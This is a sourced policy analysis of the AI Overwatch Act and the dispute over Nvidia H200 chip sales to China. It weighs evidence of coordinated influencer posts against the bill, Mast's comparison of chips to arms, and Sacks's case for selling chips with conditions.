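Much of what is known about the posts comes from Tyler Johnston's article *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, which Model Republic published on January 17. Johnston collected the posts, compared their wording and looked for signs that the accounts had taken part in paid campaigns before. The Midas Project, a watchdog group focused on AI companies, publishes Model Republic and says it takes no position on the bill.

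The table lists the accounts in order of their first post. The last column shows any link Johnston reported between the account and Influenceable, a company that pays conservative influencers to promote films and political causes.

| Account | First post (Eastern time) | Followers | Wording shared with other accounts | Reported link to Influenceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Parscale | Thursday, 10:49 a.m. | 725,000 | "House Republicans are being lied to"; "strip Trump" | His company is a partner |
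| Peter St Onge | Thursday, 10:55 a.m. | 290,000 | "strip Trump" | None |
| Joey Mannarino | Thursday, 2:35 p.m. | 658,000 | "Al" typed for "AI" | None |
| Eyal Yakoby | Thursday, 3:37 p.m. | 251,000 | "strips Trump"; a veto for Hakeem Jeffries; on Friday, "Never Trump" figures | None |
| Ryan Fournier | Thursday, 4:09 p.m. | 1.2 million | "Democrats and their Deep State partners" | Joined campaigns linked to the firm |
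| Angel Kaay Lo | Thursday, 5:26 p.m. | 16,000 | "veto power" | None |
| Not Jerome Powell | Thursday, 5:30 p.m. | 712,000 | "Al" typed for "AI"; "House Republicans are being lied to"; "Democrats and their Deep State partners" | None |
| Gentry Gevers | Thursday, 6:16 p.m. | 16,000 | "strip Trump" | Recruiter for the firm, as Johnston found later |
| Wall Street Mav | Thursday, 6:20 p.m. | 1.7 million | "Never Trumpers"; "Commander in Chief" | Disclosed paid posts for a film the firm promoted |
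| Fight With Memes | Thursday, 6:52 p.m. | 225,000 | No distinctive phrase | None |
| Laura Loomer | Thursday, 8:37 p.m. | 1.8 million | A veto for Congress and Jeffries; "Never-Trumpers" | Joined campaigns linked to the firm |
| Defiant L's | Friday, 11:53 a.m. | 1.6 million | "strips the president" | Disclosed paid posts for a film the firm promoted |

Eleven of the 13 posts appeared within 10 hours on Thursday. The last was Yakoby's second, at 2:15 on Friday afternoon, about 27 and a half hours after Parscale's.

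Johnston counted how many accounts used each theme or phrase:

- Eight wrote about winning, losing or dominating the "AI race".
- Seven wrote that the bill would "strip" Trump of power.
- Five wrote that it would hand control to Congress or the Democrats.
- Four invoked Trump's authority as commander in chief.
- Four warned of a "veto" for Democrats or Congress.
- Three named Jeffries.
- Three blamed "Never Trumpers" and former Obama or Biden officials.
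- Three referred to Trump's "constitutionally mandated authority".
- Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners".
- Two made the same typing error, "Al" for "AI".

Some of these counts rely on loose matches. In the passages Johnston quotes, only four accounts use the words "AI race", and the count reaches eight only by including variants such as Fournier's "AI Cold War". Only one of the quoted posts contains the exact words "constitutionally mandated authority", while two others have "constitutional authority". Johnston also missed that Parscale and Not Jerome Powell wrote the same sentence, which begins "House Republicans are being lied to", almost seven hours apart.

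### Were the posts coordinated?

The typing error is the strongest evidence that some of the posts had a common source. A capital I and a lowercase L look the same in many typefaces, so a writer can easily miss the mistake. Johnston attributes it to copying and pasting, but that doesn't normally change letters. The error more likely arose earlier, perhaps when software read the words from an image, and the two accounts then copied the faulty text. Apart from the typo, the quoted parts of their posts have little wording in common, so it is unlikely that one account simply copied the other's post.

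The rarer phrases connect more of the accounts. The account Not Jerome Powell shares the typo with Mannarino, the "Deep State partners" phrase with Fournier and the "lied to" line with Parscale. It is very unlikely that all four wrote their posts independently. Yakoby's Friday post also makes the same points as Wall Street Mav's about Trump's authority, his position against China and the "Never Trump" figures, in slightly different words. But Wall Street Mav's post was 20 hours old by then and Sacks had shared it, so Yakoby could have paraphrased it without seeing any private document.

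The evidence for the other accounts is weaker. "Strip" is an ordinary word for taking away power, and the White House ally who spoke to Axios used it too. Johnston chose these posts for their similarity and did not compare them with other conservative posts about the bill, so it is hard to tell how unusual the more common phrases were. St Onge's complaint that lobbyists "make the rules" in Congress is not much like the other quoted posts.

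Johnston stresses that the accounts all took up an obscure bill on the same day. This timing suggests coordination, but less strongly than it first appears to, because the hearing and the new rule had just given people who follow chip policy a new reason to discuss the bill.

Johnston himself offers the innocent explanation that someone may have passed talking points around a close-knit political community, and that people who agreed with them may have posted them for free. Political groups often do this. The fact sheet from Americans for Responsible Innovation was also a set of talking points, although its source was known. At least four of the accounts probably drew on a common text, but that does not show that anyone paid them.

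### Did anyone pay for them?

The argument that the posts were paid for rests on what some of the accounts had done before. Influenceable had a record of undisclosed campaigns. In 2023 The Texas Tribune described how the firm recruited young conservatives to promote films and political causes without revealing the business relationship. It also reported on recruitment messages offering $50 for sharing a post by Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, whom the state House had impeached. Johnston writes that in March 2025 the journalist Nick Sortor revealed that the firm was paying influencers $1,000 or more per post to criticize a plan to stop people buying soda with food aid.

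Johnston linked six of the 12 accounts to the firm, but the links vary widely. Parscale's company, Campaign Nucleus, was an Influenceable partner, and he had spoken at an event the firm sponsored. Wall Street Mav and Defiant L's had disclosed being paid to promote *Homestead*, one of the films Influenceable marketed. For Fournier and Loomer, the evidence is mainly that they supported Paxton or praised films the firm was promoting, and many conservatives did both without pay. Loomer has strongly denied taking money for her posts, although Johnston cites a Wall Street Journal report that she received funding from groups with similar political interests.

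Neither account with the typing error is among the six, so the best evidence of copying concerns two accounts with no reported connection to Influenceable. Their only link to the firm is indirect, through the phrases that Not Jerome Powell had in common with Fournier and Parscale.

A month later, Johnston reported in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that Gevers was a recruiter for Influenceable. This more direct link makes the firm's involvement more plausible, though Gevers had only 16,000 followers and his post shares little distinctive wording with the others. Johnston now called Influenceable the "likely" organizer but conceded that the finding was "not a smoking gun", since the same people may work for other firms or post without pay.

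The same article describes a similar burst of posts in Florida. Starting on February 22, 2026, five conservative accounts attacked House Bill 1007, a state bill to regulate large data centers. They published seven posts in about 27 hours, the last on the night before a committee vote. All seven warned of higher taxes or other costs for families, and six warned of lost jobs. Two accounts sent the speaker of the Florida House nearly identical messages that ended with the same emojis. The committee approved the bill 24 to 1.

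Johnston linked four of the five accounts to past Influenceable campaigns, but only Fournier had also taken part in the January posts. Johnston emphasizes that the two bursts lasted "exactly" 27 hours, but by his own timestamps they differed by 16 minutes, and the match could easily be chance. Two of the Florida posts began with "Absolutely spot on" and "Dead right", which suggests the posters were openly responding to someone else. Still, a second burst of similar messages shortly before a committee vote makes it less likely that the January one arose by accident.

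Nobody has published a contract, payment record or recruitment message for the January posts, and the Daily Caller News Foundation found no direct evidence of payment. The lack of sponsorship labels is weak evidence either way. Campaign law experts told the Tribune that regulators could do little to make influencers disclose payments for political messages, unlike payments for product advertising.

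Johnston asked Nvidia, Influenceable and nine of the accounts for comment on Friday night. None had replied when he published the next day. Nvidia also did not answer the Daily Caller News Foundation or Reuters.

### Did Nvidia pay?

With his "paid minions" remark, Mast alleged both that the influencers were paid and that Nvidia paid them. The evidence for the second allegation is weaker. Nvidia had a motive. It stood to lose billions of dollars in sales, Huang had publicly opposed the bill, and the company had lobbied hard against similar limits. But AMD sells competing chips to China, and the White House's political allies had their own reasons to defend Trump's policy. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* accepts that the posts were part of a coordinated campaign but says it is unclear which company or country funded it.

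In November 2026 Model Republic published two more investigations of online support for Nvidia. In the first, *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, Johnston identified more than 400 accounts that posed as ordinary people, mostly Americans. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times, mainly about export controls and generally on Nvidia's side. They also insulted members of Congress, including Huizenga. Johnston traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find out who was behind them. This network does not explain the January posts, because those came from well-known commentators and established accounts.

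The second investigation came closer to the January campaign. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, identified more than 80 influencers whom a marketing company called Urban Legend had probably paid to share articles on AI, including one that praised the H200 sales. Dowdell found the posts through their links, which passed through a tracking address before reaching the article. Many of the final web addresses listed Urban Legend as the source of the traffic, and an old version of its terms promised creators "fees for Conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups. This is better evidence of payment than anything known about the January posts, because it connects individual posts to a system built for paying people. Urban Legend declined to comment.

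The tracking links identify the organizer but not the client. Urban Legend works for many clients, some with conflicting aims, and three of the articles it promoted favored caution about AI. Dowdell found clues to the identity of some of the AI clients. One post was labeled an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks. Neither clue shows that Nvidia paid, and the January posts that Johnston quotes contain no tracking links.

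Later coverage was less careful. Dowdell wrote that the influencers had "likely been paid", but Udinmwen's (2026) headline, *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, presented payment as a fact. Build American AI had already appeared in a separate case, in which WIRED reported that influencers linked to the group were being paid to promote American AI and warn about China's progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. So influencers were being paid to post about AI policy in 2026, and some of those posts served Nvidia's interests. As of early December 2026, however, nobody appears to have publicly identified a payer for the January posts.

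### Who was behind the bill?

Several posts blamed Democrats for the bill. One account, Fight With Memes, claimed that "a long list of degenerate Democrats" had sponsored it, but it had no Democratic sponsors at the time. Mast introduced it with six other Republicans, including John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, and Rick Crawford, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. By the day of the vote it had 15 cosponsors, all Republicans. Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act* reported that members of both parties signed on later.

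Democrats supported the bill and helped make it stricter through the deal that added the Blackwell ban. But they were in the minority and could not have forced it through the House, which Mannarino claimed they were trying to do. Loomer also misdescribed the bill, which would let Congress block a sale, when she warned that Democrats could use it to "greenlight" sales.

The claim about former Biden staff is more accurate. Finer, one of the three witnesses at the January 14 hearing, had been a senior Biden official. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a former Democratic congressman who worked in Barack Obama's Pentagon. But the bill's supporters also included American Compass and FDD's lobbying arm, and Pottinger had worked in Trump's own White House. Wall Street Mav offered no evidence that former Democratic officials were orchestrating the coalition.

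Anthropic had hired former Biden officials too. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, became Anthropic's head of national security policy, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, joined as an adviser. Amodei openly wanted to keep the chips from China, and Anthropic would gain if Chinese competitors had less computing power. None of this shows that Anthropic wrote the bill or hired these people to promote it. Anthropic was not on the committee's list of supporters. Microsoft had endorsed the bill and could benefit from its exemption for American cloud companies.

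In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that Carson helped to found. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that the group launched a $15 million project in July to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. The donation ties Anthropic financially to Carson, a leader of the coalition behind the bill, but Anthropic announced it about two months after Mast introduced the bill.

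## Mast's case: treat AI chips like arms

Mast does not want Congress to supervise chip sales in general. In a February 2026 speech, published in The Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race, Mast Leads Effort* (2026), he said Congress had no business telling chip companies where to sell, except that these chips were for "real warfare". His argument for that exception has three premises and a conclusion:

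1. Advanced AI chips make a country's armed forces stronger.
2. Chips sold to China will help its military, even when the buyers are private companies.
3. Since 1976, Congress has reviewed foreign arms sales because they can shift the military balance.
4. Congress should therefore review sales of advanced AI chips to China.

### What the chips do for an army

At the January 14 hearing, Mast listed command and control, intelligence, cyber operations, autonomous weapons and nuclear modernization among the military uses of AI, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In February he gave more detail, saying that drones in Ukraine attack in coordinated swarms and that analysts use AI to pick out targets and track tanks and aircraft. He added that an enemy could also use AI to find gaps in American air defenses.

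Some of these uses depend more directly than others on the chips the bill covers. It applies only to data center chips, which would not include the processor inside a drone. But developers would use data center chips to train the drone's software, and an army could use them directly to analyze intelligence.

On the day of Mast's hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told another House committee that China already had chips capable of nuclear weapon design and military logistics, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Mast's first premise therefore matters only if China needs more or better chips than it has. Mast says it does. He told his committee, without giving a source, that Chinese manufacturers are lucky if 30 of every 100 advanced chips they try to make work.

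By June, Mast was emphasizing the race to build better AI models more. At an event recorded in Hudson Institute's *Securing America's AI Advantage* (2026), he repeatedly mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws. He argued that even a six-day lead with such a model matters, because Americans can use that time to repair flaws that China would otherwise exploit. This is a better argument for limiting China's total computing power, since it applies even if no buyer ever uses an American chip for the army.

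### Who would use the chips

In January, Mast named DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent as companies that buy American chips while working for the Chinese military. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies supports him on Alibaba and Tencent. A listing is evidence of military ties, but it doesn't show how a company would use a particular shipment. Mast acknowledged at the hearing that "not every chip sale is a military sale," but said many are.

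In June, he no longer made that allowance. He compared AI chips in China to a water supply that serves both civilians and the military, and said he would "jump to the conclusion" that anything sold for civil use also goes to the military. He cited "military-civil fusion", China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces. IANS's *US lawmakers warn China AI chip access risks security edge* reports that Pottinger had made the same point at the hearing.

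The June claim is harder to defend. China's policy gives the military a way to draw on civilian computing power, but that does not mean the military uses every data center. The claim is also difficult to reconcile with Mast's own bill, which requires the Commerce Department to certify that a buyer will not support China's military, even indirectly. If chips in China are like a shared water supply, no official could honestly certify any Chinese buyer, and the review would amount to a ban.

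### The arms-sales model

Mast already reviews arms sales as committee chairman. He told the hearing that he looks at proposed sales of fighter jets and their engines, missiles and avionics. This review includes parts that are not weapons by themselves, which helps his analogy between chips and arms. He said the principle is that Congress has a role "when an export shifts America's military advantage".

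The analogy is weaker when the buyer is China. Congress mostly reviews arms sales to allies and partners, because the United States has an arms embargo on China. Mast said in February that he would not sell China a fighter jet or an Abrams tank, but he concluded only that Americans should think "very seriously" before selling it chips. If chips were just like tanks, he should want to ban their sale to China, yet his bill would let H200 sales go ahead unless Congress stopped them.

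Mast said at the Hudson Institute that a rigid rule can do damage because technology and foreign relations change from day to day. He preferred a review like the one for arms sales because it leaves room for judgment.

Much of that room comes from custom. As Khawam explains, the State Department usually tells the committees about a sale informally, 20 to 40 days before it gives formal notice. Staff can then ask for classified briefings, and a committee's chairman or senior minority member can place a "hold" on the sale. The department generally waits until the two sides settle the matter. Mast's bill copies the formal notice and the 30-day wait, but Congress could bargain over chips in the same way only if the Commerce Department also adopted the custom.

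### The objection that chips are ordinary goods

The most obvious objection to Mast's analogy is that AI chips are commercial products. Companies buy them by the thousand, often to run chatbots or online services. Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo told Axios that America should always want its industry to compete for "vetted and approved commercial business".

Mast compares selling AI chips to China with selling it the F-35 fighter jet. Jet sales to China would give the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, a bigger market and more money for research, but the United States does not allow them. He also accepts that Huang could beat Huawei in China, but argues that this would be a victory for Nvidia and not for the United States, because China would get the computing power it needs.

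This is a good reply to the argument that Nvidia's revenue justifies the sales. It does less to show that a chip is like a jet, since an F-35 has no ordinary civilian use and an H200 has many. Mast himself judges a product by what it does. He said that a robot that washes the dishes doesn't concern him, but one that carries a rifle does. That test is hard to apply to chips because a buyer can switch an H200 from one task to another by running different software. Officials would have to judge the buyer instead, which is why so much of Mast's case depends on his claims about Chinese companies.

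Congress has treated a commercial product as arms before. Khawam points out that, after concerns about technology transfer to China, Congress used the defense bill for fiscal year 1999 to reclassify commercial satellites as "defense articles" and move control over their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

The large number of chips is also less of a problem because Congress would review license applications, each of which could cover thousands of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January rule to bring in only about 100 more applications a year.

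### Loyalty to Trump

Mast presents his bill as a continuation of Trump's own policy. At the hearing he credited the president's 2019 limits on chipmaking tools with widening the American lead. He also called the "know your customer" provisions in the January rule "significant", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. In his reply to Sacks on X, he praised Trump's limits before opposing the H200 sales. He refused to be a "yes-man" to Sacks or Huang and promised to give the president "the most sound advice that I can".

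Mast likes to quote Trump's cabinet in support. In February he cited Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense, would be no use if China's AI could get around it. When the moderator at the Hudson Institute asked what more the administration should do about AI, Mast proposed nothing new and said it already had "the blueprint".

Other critics of the sales also avoided blaming Trump directly. Pottinger wrote that the president might not know how much damage the H200 decision would do. Cass blamed business executives for reshaping the policy. Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the Senate version of the bill, said at the Hudson Institute that Trump likes to surround himself with competing points of view. This lets Republicans blame the H200 sales on bad advice and correct the policy without opposing the president.

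The bill follows Trump's policy on Blackwell chips, but it would hinder the H200 sales, which he announced himself.

### The testimony on January 14

All three witnesses at the hearing opposed the H200 sales. The security case depends most on the claim in Pottinger's testimony, published by FDD, that a lack of advanced chips is the "central bottleneck" preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI. He wrote that China does have brilliant engineers, plenty of data, power plants and clever AI apps.

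Pottinger's best evidence came from Chinese AI scientists who had met at Tsinghua University four days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, because of the gap in computing power. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said the gap might be widening, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent said production capacity was the main bottleneck. These scientists know the shortage first-hand, but companies that want American chips also have a reason to stress it. Pottinger also cited an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

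Pottinger used this evidence to dispute Huang's November 2025 claim that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". If that were true, he argued, Beijing would not have set aside nearly $70 billion in December to subsidize its chip industry. The subsidy is good evidence that China's leaders want to catch up, but it does not show how far behind China is.

He also attacked the idea, which Sacks favors, that selling chips to China would make it dependent on American technology. He quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who had told Chinese state media days earlier that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better". Pottinger wanted Congress to reverse the sales, which goes further than Mast's bill.

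Finer said China could make only 1 to 3 percent of the computing power that the "Western, democratic ecosystem" could produce, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. Cass cited estimates of a much smaller gap, with the United States holding a fivefold advantage. Finer was comparing what each side could manufacture, while Cass was comparing total computing capacity, which includes the chips China has imported.

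Finer, who worked in the Biden White House, said in his written statement that Chinese officials had gradually moved American technology controls to the top of their list of grievances, next to Taiwan. He took this as a sign that the controls were working. Chinese officials had also tried to bring the controls into trade talks, but the Biden administration refused. Finer also doubted the safeguards in the January rule. BusinessWorld reported that he expected them to create a lot of work for the Commerce Department and to rely on Chinese buyers telling the truth about their own customers.

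Cass also argued that every chip sent to China could leave an American buyer waiting. Nvidia had repeatedly described itself as sold out, and manufacturers were short of high-bandwidth memory and of capacity for packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory. Only Cass endorsed Mast's bill by name in his prepared statement. He called it "an important step forward" because it would require officials to explain their licensing decisions.

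Republicans on the committee were more careful than the witnesses. McCaul said "you cannot sell military-grade AI technology to China", but he did not mention the H200. Chris Smith of New Jersey asked Pottinger about China's use of AI in human rights abuses and disinformation, according to his office's *Rep. Chris Smith (R-NJ) underscores China's weaponization of AI technology* (2026). Democrats criticized Trump openly. Amo said it was as if the president were handing over American coordinates mid-battle.

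That same day, Rich McCormick told the House Science Committee that he was glad China could buy the chips, because this would keep American technology "the standard". He was one of the two Republicans who later voted against the bill.

### Why others joined

The bill's first Republican cosponsors mostly gave security reasons. Moolenaar said in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026) that Congress was responsible for ensuring that AI chips were not fueling China's military modernization or its surveillance state. Crawford, the Intelligence Committee chairman, wanted more than a review, saying the United States must "starve China of the compute they need to compete", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

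Democrats also objected to how Trump had made the decision. Meeks said at the hearing that the administration had used export controls "as a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China". A review by Congress would make such a trade harder to strike quietly, which may help explain why Meeks accepted Mast's bill although he preferred a ban. Elizabeth Warren, who cosponsored the Senate version, warned in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) that China would use American technology, copy it and then put American companies out of business.

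The table shows how well each outside group's support is documented, and whether it has a business reason to want fewer chips in China.

| Supporter | Evidence of support for Mast's bill | Business interest |
|---|---|---|
| American Compass, FDD Action, Americans for Responsible Innovation | The committee listed them in December 2025 | None apparent |
| American Security Fund, Exiger | The committee had added them by January 21, 2026 | Unclear |
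| Heritage Action | Axios reported its support in September 2026 | None apparent |
| Anthropic | Axios reported its support in September 2026 | Competes with Chinese AI developers |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Clear only for the earlier GAIN AI Act | Buy large numbers of Nvidia chips |

The first three groups on the committee's list of "industry groups" are policy and advocacy organizations. Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that AI chips are "not ordinary exports" because advanced militaries will be built on them. FDD Action warned that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. By the estimate Khawam cites, the January rule would allow nearly 900,000, less than a third of that number. That is still about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

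Anthropic took longer to make its support official. In January the company would not comment on the bill, even as Amodei condemned the sales at Davos. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that on February 10 he met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then Warren, who afterwards announced plans for a Senate version. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic supported the bill and was leaving the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group lobbying against it.

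Anthropic's security argument and its business interest both favor the bill, so its support cannot show which matters more. But business interest alone does not explain its position, because OpenAI and Google also compete with Chinese AI developers, and both belonged to the trade group that Anthropic left. OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's position. In November 2026, it backed a push in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026).

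Microsoft and Amazon have the clearest commercial motive. Both had backed the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Mast's bill doesn't give American buyers a right of first refusal, so the companies' support for the GAIN AI Act does not show that they endorsed his bill. They could still benefit from it, because Commerce would have to certify that sales to China did not reduce the supply for American buyers.

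## The case of Sacks and the White House: sell with conditions and let the president decide

Sacks's only known public comment on Mast's bill is the word "Correct", which he wrote above someone else's attack on it. He has said far more about chip exports in general, mostly before the bill existed, so any account of why he opposed it must rely largely on those remarks.

| Date | What Sacks said or did | Subject |
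|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Mocked the fear that people could smuggle AI chips "in the back of a briefcase" | Exports in general |
| July 2025 | Called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the US should take market share from Huawei | H20 sales to China |
| September 2025 | Urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act | An earlier bill on chip exports |
| October 2025 | Called himself "a China hawk" | China policy in general |
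| December 2025 | Said China was "rejecting our chips" | H200 sales to China |
| January 2026 | "Correct" | The AI Overwatch Act |
| June 2026 | Warned that overregulation could cost the US its lead over China | AI regulation in general |

His lobbying against the GAIN AI Act is the best clue to his view of Mast's bill, since both bills would put legal limits on sales that the White House wanted to control. Akin reported that the administration worried the GAIN AI Act might undermine the strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and might conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China.

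### Selling chips to weaken Huawei

Sacks says he wants to beat China in AI, as Mast does. "I want the US to win this AI race," he said in an interview that Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) reported. He disagrees with Mast about whether selling China chips helps or hurts. His interviews, together with Khawam's summary of his theory, give an argument in five steps:

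1. Chinese companies will buy AI chips from someone. If Nvidia cannot sell to them, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers get the whole market.
2. Huawei can use a protected home market to grow and then compete abroad.
3. If Nvidia sells in China, Huawei loses some of those customers, and the revenue goes to American companies and the US Treasury.
4. Chinese AI then runs on American chips, which gives Washington leverage.
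5. The risk is limited because China gets only chips that are behind the best.

Sacks made most of this argument in July 2025, when the administration let Nvidia sell the H20 again. "You just don't want to hand Huawei the entire Chinese market," he told Bloomberg, as quoted by Wccftech. He argued that Nvidia could win a large part of that market with a less capable chip. He also said the sales would blunt Huawei's efforts to win customers in the rest of the world, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, reported that he called the H20 "deprecated", an engineering term for outdated.

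In December the administration applied the same reasoning to the H200. Bloomberg (2025) reported that officials had concluded that Huawei's AI systems had comparable power, citing the CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of Huawei's processors to make up for the weakness of each one. If China can already build such systems, the H200 adds less to what it can do. But the comparison leaves out how many systems Huawei can make, which matters more to a country short of chips than the power of any one system.

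The House China Select Committee (2025) questioned the comparison in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 12. Its sources included a report that Huawei's chief executive had said the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements. He had a reason to play down those achievements, since the United States might tighten its controls if Huawei grew stronger.

Trump's defense of the sales was mostly about money. "It's not the highest level, but it's a pretty good level," he said of the H200 in remarks Forkast quoted, adding that the United States would make 25 percent on the sales. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Nvidia could earn $10 billion a year from H200s in China if Beijing allowed them in. A 25 percent share of that would bring the Treasury $2.5 billion a year.

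### How far behind is "lagging"?

Sacks defended selling the H20 and the H200 in nearly the same words, although the H200 is far more powerful. In July he said the United States was not selling its "latest and greatest" chips, and in December he said it was selling "not the best but lagging chips". Both statements were true because Blackwell was Nvidia's best line at the time.

The administration justified the sales partly by saying that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips, Bloomberg reported. Such a limit rises whenever Nvidia releases a better chip. The H200 was already two generations behind the coming Rubin chips, and in time Blackwell chips will also count as lagging. Sacks did not say that he would sell them to China then, but his reasoning would allow it.

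Mast's bill would instead set the limit as a fixed score, which Commerce could not change for at least two years after the required strategy reached Congress. This conflicts more sharply with Sacks's theory than the review of H200 sales does, since the bill would still permit those sales. If Chinese chips kept improving while the American limit stayed the same, Nvidia would eventually have nothing to sell in China that could compete with Huawei's chips. Mast could reply that this would take years, and that Congress or Commerce could raise the limit if it happened.

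Lutnick, whose department grants the licenses, took a firmer position than Sacks. He told senators in April 2026 that "we are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand* (2026). He said this included Blackwell chips, though which chips count as "best" depends on what they are compared with.

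The argument also depends on keeping the best chips from reaching China by other routes. Sacks thought there was little risk that they would. His remark about the briefcase (Benzinga, *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Dismisses AI Chip Smuggling Fears*) was part of a speech arguing that too much regulation of exports could help China catch up. A month later he called concerns about diversion "wildly blown out of proportion" (Whitford, 2025, *US AI czar says chip diversion concerns are ‘wildly’ overblown*).

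Later events have undercut those remarks. By September 2026 advanced chips had reached China through third countries, and the administration was trying to stop the flow of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026) reported that in November the administration issued new restrictions on overseas data centers, partly to counter possible smuggling.

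### Sacks on Beijing's response

Four days after Trump announced the H200 sales, Sacks said that Beijing was turning the chips down. "Apparently they don't want them," he told Bloomberg, and he thought this was because China wanted "semiconductor independence". He explained the next day that he was relying on a Financial Times report that China was about to make companies justify their purchases through a local approval process. Beijing had not publicly accepted or refused the chips.

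Sacks, the policy's main advocate, admitted that taking market share from Huawei had been "part of our calculation" but that "the Chinese government has figured that out". He still defended the decision to offer the H200.

If Beijing blocked every American chip, Huawei would have its protected market and there would be no sales revenue, but China would also gain no American computing power. A partial opening would be worse for Sacks's theory. Beijing could let in enough H200s to train China's best models and reserve the remaining demand for Huawei. Khawam described something like this in March 2026, when Beijing had given large technology companies conditional approval to import chips while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese ones too.

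In April, Lutnick gave the same explanation as Sacks. He told senators that China's central government had not yet let its companies buy the H200 because it wanted them to invest in domestic chips, The Standard reported. "We have not sold them chips as of yet," he said. In the second quarter, H200s for China still brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, Roll Call reported.

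### Lutnick's defense of the license terms

The administration responds to fears about the Chinese military by saying that it allows sales only on strict conditions. At a hearing on February 10, 2026, Lutnick said the terms were "very detailed", that his department had worked them out with the State Department, and that Nvidia "must live with" them, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026).

Reuters had reported the week before that Nvidia had not agreed to some proposed conditions, including the requirement to know who its customers are. The White House and Nvidia both wanted the sales but disagreed about the terms, and Lutnick favored the stricter terms.

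Lutnick's defense was weaker on whether the buyers would comply. When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on using the chips, he deferred to Trump. The terms bind Nvidia, which Commerce can punish, but the misuse that worries Mast would happen inside China. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that the January rule's certifications face "significant verification challenges", Khawam reported, partly because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in the country. Commerce could respond by refusing further licenses, but only if it discovered the breach.

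Congress also had trouble learning what Commerce had approved. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, asked Lutnick at the April hearing whether any H200s had gone to China. In a May 5 letter (Senator Coons's office, 2026), he asked how many chips Commerce had licensed, how many more it planned to license and how many had shipped, and he gave Lutnick a week to answer. Under Mast's bill, Commerce would have to tell two committees the number of chips in each license before issuing it.

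### One person to bargain with China

The other argument against the bill is that the president should decide on chip exports because they are part of foreign policy. This would apply even if the H200 sales were a mistake. The unnamed White House ally who spoke to Axios in January put it most clearly, asking whether Mast thought it wise to take away Trump's "ability to conduct foreign policy" and give it to "whichever party is in control of Congress". With midterm elections due in November, the ally was warning Republicans that Democrats might soon hold the power the bill would give Congress.

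Several of the January posts on X made a similar point. Without the claims about Democratic plotters, it is a serious argument. Trump offered the H200 during a trade truce and said Xi had responded positively. An offer like that is worth more if the other side believes the president can carry it out. A 30-day review ending in a vote would make the promise less certain and give members of Congress a chance to demand something in return for their support.

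The bill would still let the president refuse licenses, however, so it would interfere with his promises to allow sales more than his threats to refuse them. Congress would usually have to override his veto to block a sale he wanted, so the ally exaggerated in suggesting that the party in control could simply take over.

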